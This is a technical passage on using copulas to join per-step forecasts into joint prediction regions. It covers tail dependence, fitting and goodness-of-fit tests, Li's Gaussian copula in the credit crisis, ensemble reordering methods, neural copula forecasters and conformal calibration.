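λ_U = lim P(U_2 > q | U_1 > q) = lim (1 − 2q + C(q, q))/(1 − q) as q rises to 1.

In a forecast, the upper tail-dependence coefficient, λ_U, is the limiting probability that step 2 misses when step 1 misses, as both intervals widen. The lower coefficient, λ_L, is the limit of C(q, q)/q as q falls to 0, and measures the tendency of errors to be unusually small together.

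Under Gumbel's copula, C(q, q) = q^(2^(1/θ)). Near q = 1, a power q^a is approximately 1 − a(1 − q), which gives λ_U = 2 − 2^(1/θ). Under Clayton's copula, C(q, q)/q = (2 − q^θ)^(−1/θ), which tends to 2^(−1/θ) as q falls to 0.

The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence at any correlation ρ below 1. If the first normal variable equals a large number x, the second averages ρx, which is (1 − ρ)x below x. This gap grows with x, while the spread of the second variable around its average stays the same, so the chance that the second variable exceeds x falls to 0. In the t copula, an extreme value of the first variable often comes from a small divisor that both variables share, which makes the second variable extreme as well.

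| Copula | Kendall's tau | Lower tail λ_L | Upper tail λ_U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ρ < 1 | (2/π) arcsin ρ | 0 | 0 |
| Student t | (2/π) arcsin ρ | 2 t_(ν+1)(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))) | same as λ_L |
| Clayton | θ/(θ + 2) | 2^(−1/θ) | 0 |
| Gumbel | 1 − 1/θ | 0 | 2 − 2^(1/θ) |
| Frank | 1 + 4(D(θ) − 1)/θ | 0 | 0 |

Here t_(ν+1) is the distribution function of a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom, and D(θ) is the average of x/(e^x − 1) for x between 0 and θ.

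### One value of tau, six different joint coverages

Suppose the errors at two steps have τ = 0.5, and each step has a 95% interval. The Clayton and Gumbel copulas both have θ = 2. Joint coverage is (2 × 0.95^(−2) − 1)^(−1/2), or 90.7%, under the Clayton copula and 0.95^√2, or 93.0%, under the Gumbel. The Gaussian copula has ρ = sin(π/4) = 0.707, and numerical integration gives 92.0%. Independent errors would give 90.25%, and fully dependent errors would give 95%.

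The next table also includes a "flipped" Clayton copula, which is the copula of 1 − U_1 and 1 − U_2 when U_1 and U_2 follow a Clayton copula. Flipping moves the tail dependence from small errors to large ones. The last three columns give the chance that the step 2 interval misses when the step 1 interval misses, for 95% intervals, for 99% intervals and in the limit as coverage approaches 100%.

| Copula with τ = 0.5 | Joint coverage of two 95% intervals | Step 2 misses if step 1 does, 95% | Same, 99% | Limit (λ_U) |
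|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton, θ = 2 | 90.7% | 14% | 3% | 0% |
| Frank, θ = 5.74 | 91.1% | 22% | 5% | 0% |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.707 | 92.0% | 40% | 27% | 0% |
| Student t, ρ = 0.707, ν = 4 | 92.4% | 48% | 43% | 40% |
| Gumbel, θ = 2 | 93.0% | 60% | 59% | 59% |
| Flipped Clayton, θ = 2 | 93.5% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

With 50% intervals, the copula families differ little. The joint coverage is 37.5% under the Gaussian, t and Gumbel copulas, 37.8% under Clayton's and 38.9% under Frank's, compared with 25% for independent errors, so every family is at least halfway from independence to full dependence. At 95%, Gumbel's copula is still 58% of the way, but Clayton's is only 9%. The family therefore matters most for large errors, which lie in the upper tail and determine where a prediction region has to end.

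The difference of 2.3 percentage points grows with the number of steps. Over ten steps with τ = 0.5 between every pair, ten 95% intervals all contain the true values on 69.3% of trips under Clayton's copula and 85.0% under Gumbel's. To reach 90% jointly, each step needs a level of 98.8% under Clayton's copula, just below the 99% of the Bonferroni correction, but only 96.7% under Gumbel's. If the errors are normal, each interval is 15% narrower under Gumbel's copula, and the ten-dimensional box has about a fifth of the volume. If Clayton's copula is correct, a region built with Gumbel's would be too small and would miss far too often.

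### Fitting a family to data

Fitting starts with n observations of the k variables, such as the errors on n calibration trips at k steps. Here are five trips and two steps:

| Trip | Error at step 1 (m) | Error at step 2 (m) | Ranks | Pseudo-observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1, 2 | 0.17, 0.33 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3, 1 | 0.50, 0.17 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.5 | 4, 4 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| D | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5, 5 | 0.83, 0.83 |
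| E | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2, 3 | 0.33, 0.50 |

The copula describes the levels F_j(X_j), but the functions F_j are unknown, so the forecaster ranks the trips separately at each step and divides each rank by n + 1 to get the pseudo-observations. Dividing by n would put the largest error at exactly 1, where the density of many copulas is infinite. Dias (2022), in *Maximum pseudo-likelihood estimation in copula models for small weakly dependent samples*, shows that r/(n + 1) is also the expected level of the r-th smallest of n independent draws. The same fraction is the average coverage of a conformal interval whose half-width is the r-th smallest calibration error.

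Pseudo-observations are not a true sample from the copula because, as Hofert and colleagues note, they are neither independent nor exactly uniform. Each trip's rank depends on all the other trips.

The simplest way to estimate the parameter is to invert Kendall's tau. Of the ten pairs formed by the five trips, eight have the same order at both steps and two (A and B, B and E) have opposite orders, so the sample tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Solving the formulas for the parameter gives θ = 2τ/(1 − τ) = 3 for Clayton's copula, θ = 1/(1 − τ) = 2.5 for Gumbel's and ρ = sin(πτ/2) = 0.81 for the Gaussian. The method is quick, but a single tau can determine only one parameter, so it cannot estimate the degrees of freedom of a t copula or help choose between families.

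Maximum pseudo-likelihood, which Genest, Ghoudi and Rivest studied in 1995, uses more of the data. Each family has a density c_θ, which is high where pairs of levels are common and low where they are rare. For Clayton's copula of two variables it is

c_θ(u_1, u_2) = (1 + θ)(u_1 u_2)^(−θ−1) (u_1^(−θ) + u_2^(−θ) − 1)^(−2−1/θ).

The estimate is the θ that maximises the sum of log c_θ over all the pseudo-observations. If the family is correct, the estimate converges to the true parameter as the sample grows.

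An older approach, maximum likelihood, also assumes a formula for every one-variable distribution and estimates all the parameters at once. With many parameters the numerical search may fail, so in 1996 Joe and Xu proposed a two-stage version that fits each one-variable distribution first, then holds those fits fixed while fitting the copula. In either version, if an assumed one-variable formula is wrong, the levels are wrong, and the error shows up as dependence in the copula fit. Dias reports that Fermanian and Scaillet found a severe upward bias in the estimated dependence for this reason. Later simulations by Kim and colleagues favoured ranks whenever the one-variable distributions are unknown. Forecast errors rarely follow a textbook distribution, so ranks are the safer choice for them.

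Although maximum pseudo-likelihood uses ranks, according to Dias it tends to overestimate the dependence when the sample is small and the dependence weak, and it then has a larger mean squared error than inverting tau. She attributes this to using the expected level for each rank. For example, the level of the largest of 100 draws has a skewed distribution, with a mean of 0.990 and a median of 0.993. Using the median or the most probable value instead improved the estimates in her simulations and did not change their behaviour in large samples.

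In many dimensions, the density is hard to compute because it contains the k-th derivative of ψ. Hofert and colleagues tried to compute the 50th derivative for a Gumbel copula with standard mathematical software. One program returned 10,628, then −29,800, then other values for the same input. Another had not finished after ten minutes. A third gave the correct value, about 1,057, but could not compute the 100th derivative. They derived explicit formulas that solve the problem for five Archimedean families. In their simulations, the estimate became more accurate as the number of dimensions grew, since each observation then provides more evidence about the single parameter.

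Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau (2021), in *Copula-Based Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, later fitted copulas to the errors of neural networks in this way.

### The empirical copula

A forecaster who trusts none of the families can count instead. The empirical copula is the share of pseudo-observations that lie at or below the given levels in every coordinate:

C_n(u_1, …, u_k) = (1/n) × (number of trips whose pseudo-observation at step j is at most u_j, for every j).

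For the five trips above, C_n(0.7, 0.7) = 4/5, because every trip except D has both coordinates below 0.7.

Ludger Rüschendorf studied this estimate in 1976 and Paul Deheuvels in 1979. Deheuvels substituted the observed distribution functions into the formula that gives C from F and the quantiles. His version differs from the count above by an amount of order 1/n (Kojadinovic, 2017, *Some copula inference procedures adapted to the presence of ties*).

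If 90% of all trips stay within a fixed set of limits, the share among 200 trips has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, whether there are two limits or twenty. Estimation is harder for a forecaster who wants the best combination of levels, because that requires C at many points. Ten candidate levels at each of ten steps make ten billion combinations, and 200 trips are too few to distinguish most of them. The levels of interest are also close to 1, where data are scarce. At the 98.8% needed under Clayton's copula, only two of 200 trips exceed the limit at any one step. Dias gives this need for larger samples as one reason people estimate the one-variable distributions from ranks but use a formula for the copula.

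### Testing the fit

The empirical copula also serves as a check on a fitted formula. A common test measures the squared distance between the two at the data points:

S_n = the sum over all trips i of [C_n(Û_i) − C_θ(Û_i)]²,

where Û_i is the pseudo-observation of trip i and θ is the fitted parameter. The distance is never exactly 0, and how large it becomes by chance depends on the family and on θ. Genest and Rémillard therefore justified a simulation method, the parametric bootstrap, in 2008:

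1. Draw n new observations from the fitted copula.
2. Convert them to ranks, fit θ again, and compute S_n for the new data.
3. Repeat many times, for example 1,000.
4. The p-value is the share of simulated distances that are at least as large as the real one.

Refitting θ in each round matters because the distance for the real data also comes from a copula fitted to those same data. *Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores* (2025) applies the test to two risk scores for breast cancer. It chooses the family with the smallest distance and uses the p-values only as a warning of a poor fit. According to *Bootstrapping not under the null?* (2025), resampling the real data also works well if the test statistic is centred by subtracting the discrepancy in the original data from each resampled one.

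A good result in this test is weak evidence that a copula fits large errors, because few data points lie in the upper corner. With 200 trips, exactly ten exceed the 95% level at each step. When τ = 0.5, the expected number of trips that exceed it at both steps is 1.4 under Clayton's copula, 4.0 under the Gaussian and 6.0 under Gumbel's. Chance can change these counts by one or two, so 200 trips can often rule out Clayton's copula but may not distinguish the other two.

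Ties cause the opposite problem by making tests reject correct models. *Copula Modeling for Data with Ties* (2016) explains that rounded data tend to produce larger distances than the simulated data, which contain no ties. Kojadinovic measured the effect on a related test, which checks whether swapping the two variables leaves the copula unchanged. He drew samples of 50 to 200 pairs from Clayton and Gumbel copulas, which have this property. At the 5% level, the test rejected 1.5% to 5.2% of the samples, but it rejected every sample after he rounded the data to ten distinct values. When he imposed the ties of the real data on the simulated data, the rejection rate fell to between 0.3% and 3.9%. He does not prove that this remedy works in general.

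### Li's formula and the credit crisis

The best-known failure of a fitted copula occurred in finance. Banks pool loans and sell the pool in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses. The highest loses money only if a large share of the borrowers default, so its value depends on how likely many borrowers are to default together.

Earlier methods treated default as an event that did or did not happen within one year. In *On Default Correlation*, David X. Li (2000), of the risk-management firm RiskMetrics Group, instead gave each borrower a time until default, derived its distribution from market prices, and joined these distributions with a copula. He wrote that the joint distribution "has no unique solution" when only the one-variable distributions are known, and chose the Gaussian copula. An existing method, CreditMetrics, already used this copula without naming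 it, and the copula's correlation could be interpreted as the correlation between the returns on two firms' assets.

In one of his examples, the value of a contract depends heavily on that correlation. The contract pays one dollar if any of five firms defaults within two years. Each firm has a constant default rate of 10% a year, and the interest rate is also 10%. The contract is worth 58 cents if the firms default independently and 16 cents if they always default together, although the distribution of each firm's default time is the same in both cases.

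Li's model assumes that correlation stays constant over time and that one normal correlation for each pair describes all of the dependence. The Gaussian copula also has no tail dependence, so extreme joint defaults become close to independent. In the table for τ = 0.5, when one variable is beyond its 1% extreme, the second is too in 27% of cases under the Gaussian copula and 43% under the t copula. Both copulas are symmetric, so the same figures apply to very early defaults. Li also listed other copulas and advised comparing them at the same value of Kendall's tau or another rank measure.

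The market simplified the model further, often using a single correlation for a whole pool. *The formula that killed Wall Street* (Salmon, 2009) sets out the main criticisms made after the crash. Traders estimated correlations from the prices of credit default swaps, which insure against default. These swaps had existed for less than a decade, a period when house prices were rising and correlations were low. Correlations rose sharply when house prices fell. Paul Wilmott, a consultant in quantitative finance, had warned in 1998 that financial correlations are unstable, and Darrell Duffie of Stanford told banks that the model was unsuitable for risk management. Salmon also reports that managers relied on a single correlation without understanding the model behind it, and that the market in pooled debt grew from $275 billion in 2000 to $4.7 trillion in 2006.

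In an interview with Puccetti and Scherer (2018), *Copulas, credit portfolios, and the broken heart syndrome*, Li acknowledged that the Gaussian copula lacks tail dependence but doubted that another copula would have prevented the crisis. Analysts at Lehman Brothers had promoted the t copula for years, and users found that it made little difference to the value of tranches. He also argued that the crisis had little to do with the model because the model was never suitable for subprime mortgages, which borrowers may repay early as well as default on. This conclusion goes too far, since Li himself said that some people applied the model to mortgages by assuming a fixed rate of early repayment, and that the major rating agencies adopted the Gaussian copula around 2004 or 2005.

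His strongest point concerns the inputs. Before the crisis, his team found that new subprime mortgages were defaulting at three to seven times the rate of earlier ones, while the market still priced the related bonds near their full value. A copula cannot correct such an error. Suppose a modeller gives each of two loans a 2% probability of default when the true figure is 10%. By the upper Fréchet-Hoeffding bound, the modelled probability that both default is at most 2% under any copula, but the true probability may be as high as 10%. Salmon supports Li here, since he also blames data from the boom years and the people who used them. One of Salmon's sources, Kai Gilkes of the research firm CreditSights, said that "Li can't be blamed".

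The formula still contributed to the losses. A copula with tail dependence would have assigned more probability to many simultaneous defaults, the event that destroys the highest tranche. But no copula family would have revealed a fall in house prices that was missing from the data.

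## Joining per-step forecasts into whole trajectories, 2004 to 2026

While banks used copulas to price pools of loans, weather and wind-power forecasters used them to connect forecasts for different hours. Their models gave a probability distribution for each future hour but did not describe how the hours depended on one another, which matters for many decisions. Suppose a wind farm keeps a battery to cover shortfalls over the next six hours, and the forecast error in each hour has a standard deviation of 2 megawatts. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the six-hour total has a standard deviation of 4.9 megawatt-hours. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 12 megawatt-hours, and the farm needs a much larger battery even though the hourly forecasts are the same.

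Forecasters usually solve this by simulating trajectories, each a possible course of the whole forecast, with a value for every hour. By the converse part of Sklar's theorem, any copula can join the hourly distributions. The forecaster draws a probability level for each hour from the copula and looks up that hour's forecast quantile at that level. The methods below differ mainly in where they get the copula.

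### Wind-power scenarios

Pinson, Papaefthymiou and colleagues (2009), in *From probabilistic forecasts to statistical scenarios of short-term wind power production*, estimated the dependence from a record of past forecasts and outcomes. Their method has five steps:

1. For each past forecast and each lead time k, find the level Y_k of the power actually produced in the distribution forecast for that hour. If the forecast gave a 30% chance of at most 8 megawatts and the farm produced 8, then Y_k = 0.3. When the forecasts are reliable, these levels are uniform between 0 and 1.
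2. Convert each level to a normal value, X_k = Φ⁻¹(Y_k). A level of 0.3 becomes −0.52.
3. Estimate the covariance matrix Σ of X_1, …, X_K across all K lead times.
4. For a new forecast, draw normal values with covariance Σ and convert them back to levels with Φ.
5. At each lead time, take the quantile of the new forecast at that level.

This is a Gaussian copula, although Pinson and colleagues called the normal assumption the simplest choice and mentioned copula theory only as a way to model more complex dependence. The levels come from the distribution forecast for each occasion, so the hourly distributions can be wide in unsettled weather and narrow in calm weather while the copula changes slowly.

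To let the copula change, they updated the matrix after each new forecast whose outcomes were all known:

Σ_new = λ Σ_old + (1 − λ) X Xᵀ, with λ = 0.995.

The matrix X Xᵀ contains the products of all pairs of the new normal values. With this λ, a forecast made 200 hours ago counts about 37% as much as the newest one. The covariance matrix was then rescaled so that every variance was 1.

The test data came from a 21-megawatt wind farm in Denmark between March 2001 and April 2003 and included 16,900 forecasts, each covering the next 43 hours. Averaged over the lead times, the normal values had a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.95, close to the ideal 0 and 1. They were slightly skewed, which Pinson and colleagues attributed to less reliable forecasts at low power. After 300 hours of data, errors 12 to 32 hours ahead were strongly correlated with one another, but this pattern was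 absent after 2,500 hours. Some of this change may be chance, because the 903 correlations among the 43 lead times are estimated with an effective memory of little more than a week of weather.

They also confirmed that 10,000 simulated scenarios fell between the quantiles of the hourly forecasts in the right proportions. Scenarios drawn with any copula would pass this test, so it is weak evidence that the dependence is right. Similarly, the 43 variables can each be normal without being jointly normal. If very large errors tend to persist for many hours, a Gaussian copula, which has no tail dependence, would make long runs of them too rare.

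### Reordering by rank: the Schaake shuffle and ensemble copula coupling

Weather centres run a simulation of the atmosphere many times with slightly different starting conditions. The resulting ensemble of forecasts often has systematic errors, such as being too cold or too narrow. Forecasters correct these statistically, usually for each weather variable, place and lead time separately, which destroys the dependence between them. Estimating a correlation matrix to restore that dependence is infeasible at full scale. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2013) gives an example with five weather variables on a 500 by 500 grid, at ten heights and 72 lead times, or 900 million quantities in total.

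Clark, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2004), in *The Schaake shuffle*, had already found a way to avoid the matrix. They produced 100-member forecasts of temperature and precipitation up to 14 days ahead for stations in and around four river basins in the United States. Before the shuffle, correlations between stations in the corrected forecasts were much lower than observed at short lead times and close to zero at longer ones. The shuffle reorders the corrected values to match the rank order of observations from past dates at a similar time of year. It recovered almost all of the observed correlations between stations and between variables, along with the persistence from day to day.

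Ensemble copula coupling, or ECC, takes the rank order from the uncorrected ensemble instead. Here is a small example with four ensemble members and three lead times. Suppose the corrected forecast distributions have these quantiles at levels 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, in degrees Celsius:

- Lead time 1: 9, 12, 14, 17
- Lead time 2: 10, 13, 15, 18
- Lead time 3: 8, 11, 13, 16

| Member | Raw forecast (°C) | Rank at each lead time | Reordered forecast (°C) |
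|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11, 12, 13 | 3, 2, 4 | 14, 13, 16 |
| B | 8, 10, 11 | 1, 1, 2 | 9, 10, 11 |
| C | 10, 13, 9 | 2, 3, 1 | 12, 15, 8 |
| D | 12, 14, 12 | 4, 4, 3 | 17, 18, 13 |

Member A has the third-lowest raw temperature at lead time 1, so it receives the third-lowest corrected value, 14. It ranks second at lead time 2 and receives 13, then fourth at lead time 3 and receives 16. The Schaake shuffle would replace the raw forecasts in the table with temperatures observed on four past dates and keep the rest of the calculation the same.

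Both methods apply an empirical copula, because it depends only on ranks and the reordering preserves them. Two of the four members (B and C) are at or below the third-lowest value at all three lead times, in both the raw and reordered ensembles. If the corrected values were assigned to members at random, the average share of members meeting this condition would be (3/4)³, or 42%. *Combining low-dimensional ensemble postprocessing with reordering methods* (2015) uses the term "dependence template" for the data that supply the ranks.

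Schefzik and colleagues tested ECC on two-day-ahead forecasts for Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg over one year, using the 50-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They used the energy score, for which lower is better. It is the average distance between the simulated values and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two simulated values. Each distance covers all three cities together, so the score depends partly on the dependence between them.

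| Forecast | Temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.342 | 1.478 |
| Corrected, not reordered | 1.929 | 1.473 |
| Corrected and reordered (ECC) | 1.927 | 1.428 |

Reordering improved the pressure forecasts by 3% but had almost no effect on temperature, because temperature errors in cities hundreds of kilometres apart were nearly independent. Reordering matters more over short distances. On a map of 1,221 grid points, the corrected temperatures looked like noise until reordering restored the spatial pattern.

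The source of the ranks limits each method. The Schaake shuffle ignores current conditions, so a stormy week gets its dependence from ordinary past weeks unless the forecaster chooses similar dates. Shrestha, Robertson and colleagues (2020) found that the shuffle also cannot guarantee reliable totals over time, which river forecasts need, if the original forecasts persist much more or less from one time step to the next than real weather does. ECC reflects the current weather, but it assumes that the simulation gets the dependence right, and it gives no more trajectories than the ensemble has members. Forecasters still use ECC, and *Enhancing multivariate post-processed visibility predictions utilizing CAMS forecasts* (2024) applies it to 51 members in 30 dimensions.

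### Neural forecasters with a copula inside

With neural networks, researchers could learn the copula along with the forecast. In *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes*, Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues (2019) forecast up to 2,000 related series together. A Gaussian copula connects the series at each time step. A recurrent network models dependence over time by taking the values simulated for one step as input to its forecast of the next.

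For 2,000 series, a full correlation matrix has almost two million separate entries. Salinas and colleagues used the form Σ = D + V Vᵀ, where D is diagonal and V has ten columns. Each series then combines ten shared factors with its own noise, so 22,000 numbers describe the whole matrix. The network computes these numbers at every step, which lets the dependence change with the time of day.

The model puts each series on a common scale by replacing each value with its level among 100 past values of that series, then converting the level to a normal value. The network forecasts the means, variances and covariances of these normal values. The forecast distribution of a single series depends on both the record of past values and the network, so the model does not separate the one-variable distributions from the dependence as cleanly as Sklar's theorem does. The conversion also assumes that each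 series keeps the same distribution over time, which fails for a series with a trend unless the forecaster removes the trend.

Salinas and colleagues compared the models on six datasets, including traffic, electricity use and Wikipedia page views. Their main measure, CRPS-Sum, applies the formula of the energy score to the total of all the series. The next-best model scored 40% higher (worse) than theirs on average. A version of their model that divided each series by its mean, instead of converting it to levels, scored 3.4 times as high as the full model. Nearly all of that difference came from Wikipedia, where the simpler version scored 1.483 and the full model 0.086. On electricity and taxi data, the simpler version did slightly better. Converting to levels thus helped mainly where the series differed greatly in size.

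Drouin, Marcotte and Chapados (2022), in *TACTiS*, replaced the Gaussian copula with one that a network learns without a fixed formula. The joint density of d values is the copula density multiplied by the one-variable densities:

p(x_1, …, x_d) = c(F_1(x_1), …, F_d(x_d)) × f_1(x_1) × … × f_d(x_d).

One part of the network produces a flexible increasing function for each F_j. Another part builds the copula density one variable at a time:

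c(u_1, …, u_d) = 1 × c_2(u_2 | u_1) × c_3(u_3 | u_1, u_2) × …

Each factor is a histogram between 0 and 1. The network sets the heights of its bars with an attention mechanism, which weights the known values and the levels already drawn by their relevance. Because the model treats each value as a separate item with its own time stamp, it can fill gaps as well as forecast, and the series can have different measurement times.

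A copula must have uniform one-variable distributions, but the formula guarantees this only for u_1. Drouin and colleagues therefore trained the model with the variables in random order. They proved that at the training optimum, every order gives the same density. Since any variable can come first, all of them are then uniform. On five datasets with 107 to 862 series, TACTiS had the best CRPS-Sum on three. A classical smoothing method was best on monthly economic data, and the model of Salinas and colleagues was best on solar power.

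Random ordering takes a lot of computation because ten variables have 3.6 million possible orders. Ashok, Marcotte and colleagues (2023) proved in *TACTiS-2* that ordinary training without random ordering need not give a valid copula. Suppose, for example, that the first part of the network learns the square of the correct level, so that a value at the 90% quantile gets 0.81 instead of 0.9. If the second part learns the density of these squared levels, the joint density is still right, and the training objective does not penalize the mistake. But the learned "copula" does not have uniform one-variable distributions, and a level of 0.81 does not mean an 81% chance of a value that low or lower.

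They solved this by training in two stages, as Joe and Xu had done for simpler copulas in 1996. They first trained the one-variable distributions as if all the values were independent, then froze them and trained the copula. This gives a valid copula if data and network capacity are unlimited. TACTiS-2 had the best CRPS-Sum on four of the same five datasets and took two to six times less computation to train than TACTiS. It also gave the observed values a higher likelihood on all five datasets, by a clear margin on three. The likelihood result is more informative, since Ashok and colleagues cite earlier work showing that likelihood detects errors in the dependence better than distance-based scores do.

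### Pretrained models that output only quantiles

By 2025, much of the interest in forecasting had moved to large models pretrained on many kinds of series, which can forecast a new series without further training. Several of the best, including TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and TiRex, output quantiles for every future step at once but, like the wind-power forecasts of 2009, give no joint distribution across steps.

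One way to generate whole trajectories is to simulate one step, feed the result back into the model and repeat. Generating 100 trajectories of 14 steps this way takes 1,400 model runs. In *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues instead ran the model once and joined its per-step forecasts with a Gaussian copula in which the correlation between steps i and j is ρ^|i−j|. They set ρ to the correlation between successive past values of the series.

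On 4,227 daily series, this was 3.7 times faster than step-by-step simulation for Chronos-Bolt, 72 times faster for TiRex and 100 times faster for TimesFM. The trajectories were as good or better on a score that compares the differences between pairs of steps with those in the real series. The distributions at single steps were often better too, because early errors in step-by-step simulation grow as the model builds on them.

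The simple formula for the correlations measures how closely successive values follow each other, but trajectories should reflect the dependence between forecast errors. Suppose each value of a series is 0.9 times the previous one plus independent noise. The formula gives correlations of 0.90 between steps 1 and 2 and 0.39 between steps 1 and 10. For the best possible forecasts, the actual correlations between the errors are 0.67 and 0.18, because later steps include noise that has not yet occurred at step 1. Trajectories from the formula therefore stay too close to their early course, and a joint region based on them tends to be too small. Baron and colleagues also trained small networks to predict the copula's parameters, which improved the trajectories further.

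*Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) suggests other copulas for the same purpose, such as a Student t copula when extreme values tend to occur together, or ensemble copula coupling (ECC) when a reference ensemble exists.

Such choices are difficult to compare fairly because changing the simulation method usually also changes the distributions at single steps, as in the comparison by Baron and colleagues. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) keeps the simulated values at each step the same and changes only how they combine into trajectories.

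A rival approach generates whole trajectories directly, without a separate copula. *PathFM* (2026) introduces such a model and describes copulas learned on top of finished forecasts, including TACTiS and TACTiS-2, as ad hoc. The drawback is that the model has to learn the distribution at each step and the dependence between steps together, whereas a copula leaves the per-step forecasts of a good pretrained model unchanged.

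### From simulated trajectories to a joint region

All of these methods produce trajectories, and a forecaster can turn any set of them into a joint region by widening a band until it contains the required share. For 1,000 trajectories and a joint target of 90%:

1. Choose a per-step level, such as 90%. At each step, the band runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile of the 1,000 simulated values.
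2. Count the trajectories that stay inside the band at every step.
3. If there are fewer than 900, raise the level at all steps and count again.

A direct calculation gives the same answer. Let u_j be the quantile level of a trajectory at step j. The trajectory lies entirely inside the band once the per-step coverage reaches the largest value of |2u_j − 1| over all steps. The forecaster computes this maximum for every trajectory and takes the 900th smallest.

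For example, if the sizes of the deviations from the median over ten steps have the shared-disturbance copula described earlier, the band contains 900 trajectories at a level of about 98.1%.

This calculation gives a region that contains the intended share of simulated trajectories, but it may not contain the real trajectory at the same rate. Split conformal prediction relies on exchangeability, and the simulated trajectories are exchangeable with the real one only if the model's joint distribution is correct. Sun and Yu make the same point about Bayesian neural networks, which also simulate outcomes from a fitted model and have no finite-sample coverage guarantee.

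Errors in the single-step distributions can greatly reduce joint coverage. In the example, if the real and modeled deviations are both normal but the real standard deviation is 25% larger, each 98.1% interval contains the outcome only 94% of the time, and joint coverage falls from 90% to 71%. An incorrect copula can also reduce it, even when every single-step distribution is right. If the sizes of ten deviations follow Clayton's copula with a Kendall's tau of 0.5, but the forecaster simulates them from Gumbel's copula with the same tau, the band has 77% joint coverage instead of 90%.

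Pretrained models add a further weakness, because their quantiles often stop at 10% and 90%. A 90% joint region needs quantiles at least as extreme as 5% and 95% at every step. Baron and colleagues fill in these tails with an exponential formula, which would determine the edges of a region built this way.

A band built from a small set of trajectories can cover too few new outcomes even when the model is perfect. For example, a band that runs from the lowest to the highest of 50 trajectories at each of ten steps contains all 50, because they define its edges. A new outcome from the same distribution has a 2/51 chance of being the lowest or highest of the 51 values at any one step, so it falls inside the band at that step with probability 49/51, or 96%. By Boole's inequality, the joint coverage could be as low as 1 − 10 × 2/51, or 61%. Simulating thousands of trajectories removes this problem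 but does not correct a wrong model, and ECC cannot produce more trajectories than the ensemble has members.

A guarantee therefore requires comparing the forecasts with real outcomes the model has not seen. In 2021, Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau moved the copula to this stage by fitting it to a network's errors on a calibration set.

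## Copulas fitted to calibration errors, 2021

Fitting a copula to calibration errors doesn't change the forecasting model, which only has to output one number for each target. Messoudi and colleagues developed the method for multi-target regression, which predicts several numbers from one input, such as the future prices of 16 products. The same mathematics applies when the targets are the steps of a forecast. A year earlier, the group had treated the errors as independent, and the resulting regions were usually too large.

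### From a matrix of scores to a box

The method has six steps:

1. Train a neural network f on part of the data and keep n other examples for calibration.
2. Train a second network on the same training data to predict how large the first network's error will be for each target.
3. For each calibration example i and target j, compute a normalised score s_ij, which is the actual error divided by the predicted size of the error.
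4. Put the scores in a matrix with one row per example and one column per target, and fit a copula C to its rows.
5. Find the level u at which C(u, …, u) = 1 − α.
6. For each target j, let q_j be the quantile of column j at level u.

The normalised score is

s_ij = |y_ij − f_j(x_i)| / (e^(m_j(x_i)) + β),

where m_j(x) is the second network's prediction of the logarithm of the error. Predicting the logarithm ensures that the predicted size e^m is positive. The constant β keeps the denominator away from 0 when the second network predicts a tiny error. Messoudi and colleagues set it to 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation, since they had rescaled the data to have a standard deviation of 1.

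For a new input x, the region is a box centred on the predictions f_j(x), with half-width q_j(e^(m_j(x)) + β) for target j. If q_j is 2, β is 0.1 and the second network predicts an error of 0.4, the half-width is 2 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 1. If the network predicts 1.4, the half-width is 3. The box is therefore larger for inputs with larger predicted errors, whereas CF-RNN uses the same widths for every series.

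Step 5 applies Sklar's theorem. The new outcome lies in the box when its score for each target j is at most q_j, which has probability C(F_1(q_1), …, F_k(q_k)) = C(u, …, u). Many combinations of unequal levels would also give 1 − α. Messoudi and colleagues used a common level because they had no reason to treat some targets more cautiously than others, and they described choosing unequal levels as an open question.

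Normalising also affects the copula. Some inputs are hard to predict for every target, so their raw errors are large together. Dividing by the predicted error removes part of this shared difficulty, which can weaken the dependence that allows a smaller box.

### The common level under three copulas

Messoudi and colleagues compared three copulas. The independence copula needs no fitting and gives the Šidák level, u = (1 − α)^(1/k).

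For Gumbel's copula, putting the same u in every coordinate gives k equal terms in the sum:

C(u, …, u) = exp(−[k(−ln u)^θ]^(1/θ)) = u^(k^(1/θ)).

Setting this equal to 1 − α gives

u = (1 − α)^(k^(−1/θ)).

One formula in the preprint lacks the minus sign after "exp" and would produce values above 1, but the final expression for the level is correct. The exponent k^(1/θ) acts as an effective number of independent targets. With k = 10 and θ = 2 it is 3.2, so ten dependent targets need the same level as about three independent ones. Messoudi and colleagues estimated θ by maximum pseudo-likelihood. They chose this family because it covers independence and positive dependence, and their earlier results suggested that the dependence was positive.

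The empirical copula has no formula to solve for u, but C_n(u, …, u) never decreases as u increases, so bisection can find the level by testing the midpoint of an interval, keeping the half that contains the answer, and repeating. Sorting the trips by their largest pseudo-observation gives the same result. For the five trips in the earlier example, the larger of the two pseudo-observations is 0.33 for trip A, 0.50 for B, 0.67 for C, 0.83 for D and 0.50 for E. A joint target of 80% requires four trips in the box, so u is the fourth smallest value, 0.67. The half-widths are then the fourth smallest errors at each step, 1.1 and 1.5 metres, and only trip D is outside.

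For ten steps, a joint target of 90% and normal errors, the levels are:

| Copula | Per-step level | Half-width, in standard deviations | Volume of the box, relative to Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (Bonferroni) | 0.990 | 2.58 | 100% |
| Independent | 0.9895 | 2.56 | 94% |
| Gumbel, θ = 1.25 (τ = 0.2) | 0.983 | 2.40 | 49% |
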